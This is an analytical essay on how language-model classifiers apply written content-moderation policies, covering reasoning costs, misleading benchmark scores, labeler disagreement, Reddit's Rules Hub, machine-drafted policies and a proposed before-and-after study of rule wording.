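Every rule a company checks adds to its costs. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American bank Capital One, presents a small classifier that compares each input with a list of policies and gives a verdict on each one. The classifier can reason about every policy, about none, or only about those it predicts will be difficult.

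| Setting | F1 on new policies | Average time per input | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 86.6% | 2.6 seconds | 116 |
| Reasoning where needed | 88.2% | 7.5 seconds | 669 |
| Reasoning about every policy | 88.2% | 11.6 seconds | 1,069 |

Checking the invented bank's million messages one after another would take this system about 31 days without reasoning, 86 days with selective reasoning and 134 days with full reasoning. A real company would run many copies at once, but it would still have to pay for the computing. The extra 1.6 points of F1 might not be worth that cost to a company whose rules are easy to apply.

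Reasoning helped mainly on difficult policies, where it raised F1 by seven to nine points earlier in training. Even after training, F1 was 63.5% on difficult policies, compared with 90% on easy ones. Late in training, when the model used reasoning, it changed about 23% of its verdicts from wrong to right and about 17% from right to wrong.

Other tests of reasoning also gave mixed results. Reasoning raised Nemotron's score by 11 points on the games scenario but lowered it by 13 on the film scenario. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, its F1 on new policies fell from 87% at the lowest reasoning setting to 78% at the highest, while the average time rose from 8 to 63 seconds. Song and colleagues found that training PolicyShiftGuard to reason reduced its F1, although reasoning improved some general models.

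Reasoning helped most in the test that paired each of two rules with each of two cases, where the model had to compare a number in the rule with a number in the case. It may help more when a rule requires several explicit steps like this than when the difficulty is deciding what a vague word covers.

### What a benchmark score can hide

A high score on a benchmark, a set of labeled examples for comparing models, may not mean that a model used the policy. Sadhu and colleagues trained a simple program to recognize violations from the words in each case, without giving it the rule. It did so well on four of seven public compliance benchmarks that the researchers think those four can't test whether a classifier uses a rule. On DynaBench, it ranked a violation above a permitted case about 98% of the time. Nemotron's domain scores may have the same weakness because they come from a test by DynaBench's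 developers.

Testing a classifier on a list of policies can also inflate its score. Kazemi Rad and colleagues count an input as correctly flagged if it breaks any policy on the list, even if the classifier picked the wrong one. Their classifier's F1 was 88% by this measure, but about 80% when scored policy by policy. The lower figure is more relevant to a bank that has to tell a customer which rule a message broke. Their test policies were also synthetic, so real ones could give different results.

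Low scores can mislead too, because the people who labeled the examples may have followed instructions that the model never received. Bluesky does not publish the detailed rules its human moderators use for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Majumdar and colleagues could give the models detailed rules only for the categories that Bluesky labels automatically, and even those rules came from the company that supplies the labeling software. If a model disagrees with Bluesky's moderators about whether a post is rude, an outsider cannot tell whether the model misapplied the rule or the moderators used a different one.

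The labels for reclaimed slurs raise a similar difficulty. Chance and Chang relied on annotators who had been asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group the slur targets. The basic prompt gave the models only the task definition. Some of the disagreement between the models and the annotators may therefore come from the prompt not saying whether the author belonged to the group.

Sometimes the policy has no single correct reading. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, disagreed about some Bluesky posts, and two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision. The two researchers had only fair agreement with each other. When one model labeled a post rude and the other labeled it safe, the researchers chose the same answer just 40% of the time. Bluesky would have to decide what it means by "rude" before a better classifier could settle such cases.

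*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) recommends scoring a model separately on the examples where labelers agree and those where they disagree. A low score where labelers agree suggests a problem with the model, provided it received the same instructions as the labelers. A low score where they disagree may mean that the policy needs revision.

### From small classifiers to frontier models

These results suggest that a ban on threats would probably work almost immediately for the invented bank, because threats appear in the text and resemble what models already treat as harmful. A ban on recommending particular stocks might also work well, because the recommendation appears in the text. An exception for customers who have paid for investment advice would be riskier, because the classifier might keep flagging recommendations that the policy now permits, as LPG usually did when researchers replaced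 a ban with a permission. The rule against coaxing indebted customers into loans would be even harder to apply, because it depends on the purpose of a message and on facts about the customer.

Larger models have some of the same problems. GPT-5.2 often confused harmful intent with usable instructions, and GPT-5.4 answered both sides of an image pair correctly less than half the time. But GPT-5.4 took only about a second per image, which left little time for reasoning, so its score may understate its ability.

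The worst results, however, came from small classifiers that had to answer immediately or had specialized in safety. A frontier model with time to reason may not do as badly. The general models in the Bluesky study followed a long policy better than the safety classifiers did, and Gemini 3 Flash handled unfamiliar image policies well. The newest models tested were Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, and Google and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

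A frontier model helps a deployer only if the deployer can afford to use it. A bank might use a frontier model to audit a few thousand messages a month, but use a small classifier to check every reply before the customer sees it. The small classifier's mistakes would then affect which replies the bank blocks.

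## How rules are rewritten so that a model can apply them

If the bank's classifier keeps misapplying a rule, the bank can look for a better classifier or reword the rule until the classifier applies it correctly. Rewording takes much less work, because a classifier that reads the policy needs no retraining. But the classifier then influences the text again, and drafters who once wrote for word filters or hurried reviewers may now have to write for a language model.

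Language models remove some old limits, including the limit on how long a policy can be. In a talk transcribed in *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* (Iyer, 2024), Willner said that a policy for human moderators could run to perhaps five or six pages. People cannot apply a hundred-page document to a thousand posts a day. They read the rules once, form a rough idea of them and rely on it until they get into trouble. A language model receives the whole text with every post, so the text can include definitions and exceptions that no moderator would remember. Facebook's nudity rule could, for example, describe and exempt every photograph that has won a Pulitzer Prize, which would have covered Nick Ut's picture from Vietnam.

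### A self-harm policy for teenagers

Vys, an organization that works on child safety, wrote an open-source policy on teenage suicide and self-harm with Zentropi, the company behind CoPE. Vys' *[What It Takes] To Write LLM-Friendly Content Moderation Policy* describes how. The policy sorts content into four zones, each with its own action:

1. Remove it.
2. Leave it up behind a warning, and keep it out of feeds, search results and recommendations.
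3. Keep it out of the same places, but show no warning.
4. Leave it alone.

Vys wrote one policy for ages 13–15 and another for ages 13–17, and decided separately for each where every category belonged.

| Content | Ages 13–15 | Ages 13–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Active suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life) | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
| Passive suicidal ideation (a wish not to be alive, without thoughts of acting on it) | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |
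| Education that follows safe-messaging guidelines | Zone 4 | Zone 4 |

The middle zones exist because removing everything could discourage teenagers from seeking help and cut them off from stories of recovery, which some research suggests can protect against suicide. Vys considered that benefit unproven for younger teenagers, so it accepted more mistaken removals in the policy for that age group.

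Facebook was already showing doubtful posts to fewer people, without removing them, when platforms relied mainly on conventional classifiers. The new classifiers make it easier to sort content this finely. One of Vys's categories covers teenagers who try to counsel someone in a suicidal crisis, and a platform can now start with a written definition of this category instead of a large set of labeled messages. The platform still has to get its users' ages from another source.

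Policies on sensitive subjects usually depend on people interpreting them flexibly, and Vys concedes that machine execution "removes much of that elasticity in exchange for consistency". The policy text needs precise language, explicit defaults and clearly bounded outcomes. Suppose a 15-year-old sends a message that persuades a desperate friend to call a crisis line. A moderator might leave the message up, but the policy for younger teenagers requires the removal of attempts to counsel a peer in an active crisis, so a classifier that applied it faithfully might well flag the message.

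It is hard to tell how much of this rigidity is due to the model. Vys removes peer counseling because it thinks younger teenagers lack the emotional control and clinical knowledge to do it safely. That reason would apply whether a person or a model enforced the rule. Vys also gives no example of a clause that it would have worded differently for human moderators. Facebook's reviewers had lost much of their discretion by 2009, long before anyone wrote policies for language models.

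Having four zones also creates more chances for error. CoPE outputs only 1 or 0, so a platform that used it might ask whether a post belongs in Zone 1, then if not, Zone 2, and if not, Zone 3, with anything left over going in Zone 4. If the classifier answered each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would put a harmless post in Zone 4 only 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time. A drafter who saw that figure might merge two zones.

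### How much the wording matters

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) measured how a policy's wording and layout affect a model's decisions. Moderators from a large music platform and the researchers, who work at Spotify, labeled 2,115 requests that users had typed to create playlists. The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small general model, several versions of the same policy and had it assign requests to categories such as hate, self-harm or "not violating".

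The model was most accurate with the version of the policy that used sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one. In a separate test, adding facts and examples to the policy improved accuracy on average, though not equally for every category. The model seems to have benefited from extra information, but not from extra wording. Willner and Chakrabarti had similarly advised formatting the prompt properly, putting its parts in a sensible order and defining the categories carefully.

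Two versions of the policy, one that changed only its punctuation and one that made its phrasing more concise, were right 78.9% and 79.0% of the time but labeled some requests differently. At those rates, each version would be wrong about roughly 210 of every 1,000 requests. Switching between them could change anywhere from almost none of those 1,000 decisions, if both versions made the same errors, to about 420, if they were wrong about entirely different requests. Even if 420 decisions changed, a manager who looked only at accuracy would see almost no difference.

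Palla and colleagues treat the prompt as a separate document, so none of this has to affect the policy that people read. But they worry that experts will start to favor rules a model can process easily, even when those rules fit the policy's aims less well. They compare the possible result with the Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, a set of American broadcasting guidelines that made local stations more alike. They do not name a platform that has simplified a policy for this reason. GPT-4o-mini is an old model by now, but the much newer GPT-5.4-mini was also sensitive to rewording under some policies.

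They also suggest keeping a "prompt genealogy", a log of each change to a prompt and the reason for it. An auditor could use the log to see whether a drafter dropped an exception because the company no longer wanted it or because the model kept misapplying it.

### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit's new tool, Rules Hub, uses language models to judge whether a post or comment matches the intent of a rule the community wrote for itself. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities and opened it to all newly created ones in August 2026. Together with two other tools, it should eventually take over AutoMod's enforcement work.

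Moderators choose which rules the tool enforces. They also decide whether it removes a suspected violation, filters it or sends it to a queue for review, according to Reddit's announcement, quoted by Social Media Today. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) adds that moderators can test a rule on older posts before switching it on and read logs to see why the tool acted.

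AutoMod kept the rule for users separate from the patterns for the program, so moderators had little reason to change the rule. Rules Hub brings the two closer because moderators write a rule in plain language and the model applies it. If the preview shows the tool removing harmless jokes under a rule against insults, the quickest fix is to edit the rule. Rules Hub may therefore influence written rules more than AutoMod did, even though it interprets them far better.

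Classifiers could make rules less mechanical. The moderators of r/Minecraft, for example, might drop their restriction on links from new users if a model could reliably apply their general request to keep self-promotion to a minimum. Reddit similarly wants communities to rely less on thresholds for account age and karma (a score based on other users' votes), because they also block genuine newcomers.

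Reddit's vice president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoMod, according to *Reddit mods*, a news brief by Ray and Scott published by ZURB. The brief also quotes the moderator who said that the tool could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. Reddit says that the tool isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

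The complaint comes second-hand from one moderator, and the brief does not list the other six rules. Those rules may have been vague, but they may also have depended on facts outside the post. Enforcing a limit of one promotional post a week requires the user's posting history, and enforcing a ban on reposts requires the community's archive. Clearer wording would not help with either. The moderators could keep AutoMod for those rules, enforce them by hand or stop enforcing them. The figure of two in eight therefore measures what the tool could enforce in one community and does not show whether anyone rewrote a rule.

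### When a score chooses the rule

Software can also draft the policy. When Willner built his classifier for requests to undress people in photographs, he described what he wanted to catch and supplied some examples. Zentropi's system then generated a labeler that also handled subtler patterns he had not specified.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, automated more of the work. Their system, Deep Policy Research, starts with a one-sentence definition of a kind of harmful content and repeats three steps:

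1. A language model looks for gaps in the current draft and writes web searches to fill them.
2. It extracts possible rules from the results, removes irrelevant ones and merges duplicates.
3. It groups the rules by subject and gives each group a title and summary.

After three rounds, the researchers gave the finished policy to a separate model, which used it to label test examples. They kept that model fixed, so any difference in its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) came from the policy. In a test covering sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, averaged an F1 of 75% with the one-sentence definitions and 79% with the machine-written policies.

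A harder test used advertisements from Taboola, an advertising company where some of the researchers work. The researchers replaced one section of a human-written policy at a time and left the rest unchanged. The table shows F1 scores when the model answered each question once.

| Subject of the section | Section removed | One-sentence definition | Machine-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
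| Misleading ads | 71% | 70% | 73% | 74% |
| Financial claims | 50% | 55% | 60% | 83% |
| Exploitative ads | 79% | 84% | 91% | 92% |
| Offensive ads | 71% | 68% | 79% | 89% |

The human-written sections did best in every row, but the margins varied widely. Wu and colleagues explain that the rules on financial claims depend heavily on Taboola's own compliance language and disclaimers, which are hard to find on the open web. A company that let such a system write its policy would tend to get rules that others have already published.

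Some of the machine-written rules would make little sense to a person trying to follow them. One is that messages related to sexual content often use fewer first-person pronouns and more second-person ones, which the system took from a student newspaper's report on how sex offenders write. This may help a detector, but it would be unreasonable to forbid people to write "you". The paper also prints human-written rules for comparison, which it describes as illustrative and not Taboola's official policy. These mostly name things an advertiser can avoid, such as pictures of anyone famous who died in the last six months. A reviewer who knows when the person died can also enforce that rule easily.

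Wu and colleagues used the F1 scores to compare whole policies after the drafts were written, not to choose which rules went into them. But a company that tried several drafts and adopted the one with the highest score would be choosing its rules based on how well the classifier applied them.

The invented bank shows how this could remove a rule. Its test set has 1,000 messages, of which 100 count as violations. Of these, 80 recommend a stock and 20 coax an indebted customer into a loan. Draft A forbids only stock recommendations, while Draft B also forbids coaxing. The classifier recognizes stock recommendations easily but coaxing poorly.

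| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 76 | 86 |
| Permitted messages flagged | 4 | 34 |
| Precision | 95% | 72% |
| Recall | 76% | 86% |
| F1 | 84% | 78% |

Draft B is closer to what the bank wants and catches more violations, but Draft A has the higher score. In general, adding a clause raises F1 only if:

correct new flags ÷ all new flags > F1 before the change ÷ 2

Draft A's F1 is 84%, so a new clause raises the score only if more than 42% of the flags it adds are correct. The clause on coaxing adds 40 flags, and only 10 of them (25%) are correct. This threshold rises with the policy's score, so a rule that is difficult to apply is harder to add to a policy that already scores well. The bank could avoid this by first deciding which harms to forbid, then using the scores only to choose among wordings for each one.

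### The need for a golden set

All these methods depend on a golden set of carefully labeled examples. Vys labeled more than 1,100 pieces of content under both of its policies, which required at least 2,200 decisions. People have to agree on the labels, and for some rules they may not.

In his talk, Willner said that Facebook asked 12 employees, who had been reporting child sexual abuse material for a year, to decide separately which images the company should report. They agreed about 40% of the time. Willner probably meant that all twelve agreed on about 40% of the images, because with two possible answers, at least 45% of the pairs of people must agree on any image, even if the group splits evenly. Fairly reliable people can still disagree this often as a group. If each person independently gave the usual answer 93% of the time, all twelve would do so for 0.93¹², or about 42%, of the images.

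A company can get consistent labels without agreement by letting one person decide them all. The founder of a small company could label 300 examples in a few days, and the classifier could learn from the policy to match those labels quite well. But if other people would have labeled the examples differently, customers and staff won't be able to predict what the rule forbids. The classifier could score well on the founder's golden set even though the policy was no clearer to anyone else.

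A company may also be tempted to leave out the examples that people disagree about. Suppose a classifier gets 98% of the 800 easy examples in a golden set right, but only 60% of the 200 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is about 90%. If the company drops the hard examples, accuracy rises to 98%, though the classifier hasn't changed. *Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024) argues that accuracy is misleading partly because it ignores the difference between easy and hard cases. A drafter could go further and narrow the rule until it covers only the easy cases, much as the bank did when it reduced harmful financial advice to stock recommendations.

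Because violations are rare, a random sample would have given Vys too few examples to test, so it included extra content from Zone 1. This makes it possible to estimate recall, but it inflates precision. Estimates for small categories are still uncertain. If 20 examples show teenagers counseling a friend in crisis and the classifier finds 18 of them, its measured recall is 90%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

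Harms that develop over months are even harder to label. A labeler might need an hour to read a customer's conversations with the bank's chatbot and judge whether the customer is becoming dependent on it. If three labelers each reviewed the same 300 customers, labeling the golden set would take 900 hours, and they might still disagree about what counts as dependence. An organization that adopts only rules it can test would leave out a rule about dependence.

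### A before-and-after study

Rules Hub is a good place to study whether policy-reading classifiers change the rules people write. Reddit's communities write their own rules, many of which are public, and they are getting the tool at different times. The study could follow the example of researchers who built a dataset of 67,545 Reddit rules and a program to classify them. Those researchers also followed communities after moderators added rules, but they studied how members viewed their community's governance, not how detection tools affected the rules' wording.

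A new study would save copies of communities' rules before Rules Hub arrived and again several months later. Researchers could then record whether moderators had:

- added or deleted a rule
- replaced a word that calls for judgment, such as "excessive", with something observable
- added definitions, examples or exceptions
- dropped a mechanical condition, such as a minimum account age

If the tool gives moderators more freedom in how they write rules, they will probably drop mechanical conditions and keep or add rules that call for judgment. If it requires them to write in a new style, they will probably add definitions and stated boundaries, and may drop rules the tool cannot apply. Both could happen in the same community.

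Rules also change for other reasons, so the study needs communities that are still waiting for the tool:

effect = change in communities with Rules Hub − change in communities without it

If the share of communities with a minimum account age fell from 40% to 30% where moderators have the tool and from 40% to 37% where they don't, the tool's estimated effect would be a fall of 7 percentage points. The 700 test communities would be a poor choice for this comparison because they included members of Reddit's moderator council, who may be unusually interested in moderation tools. The wider release planned for later in 2026 should provide a more typical group. New communities have no earlier rules, but researchers could compare those created shortly before the August opening with those created shortly after.

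Rules Hub is optional, which would dilute the result. If 20% of communities with access use it, and it leads an extra 10% of those communities to rewrite a rule, rewriting rises by only 2 points among all communities with access. If about 10% of communities would rewrite a rule anyway, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points with 700 communities in each group, so a 2-point effect could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 in each group, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and the effect would be easy to distinguish from chance.

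Reddit is making this research harder. The Next Web reports that the company is further restricting access to its public API and will require people to log in to use the older version of its site. It is changing other moderation tools at the same time, which might lead communities to drop their account-age limits.

The text of a rule doesn't always show what moderators enforce. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that communities moderated in ways they had not documented, including differences in what language they tolerated, and that they enforced seemingly shared norms differently. If moderators add a sentence about swearing after installing Rules Hub, they may only be writing down what they already did. A comparison of the rule texts would then show a change, even though members could post the same things as before.

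Researchers would therefore also need to ask moderators why they edited each rule, preferably within a few days, while they still remember. A moderator who changed a rule after seeing the preview flag the wrong posts could say whether they would have kept the old wording if the tool had been better.
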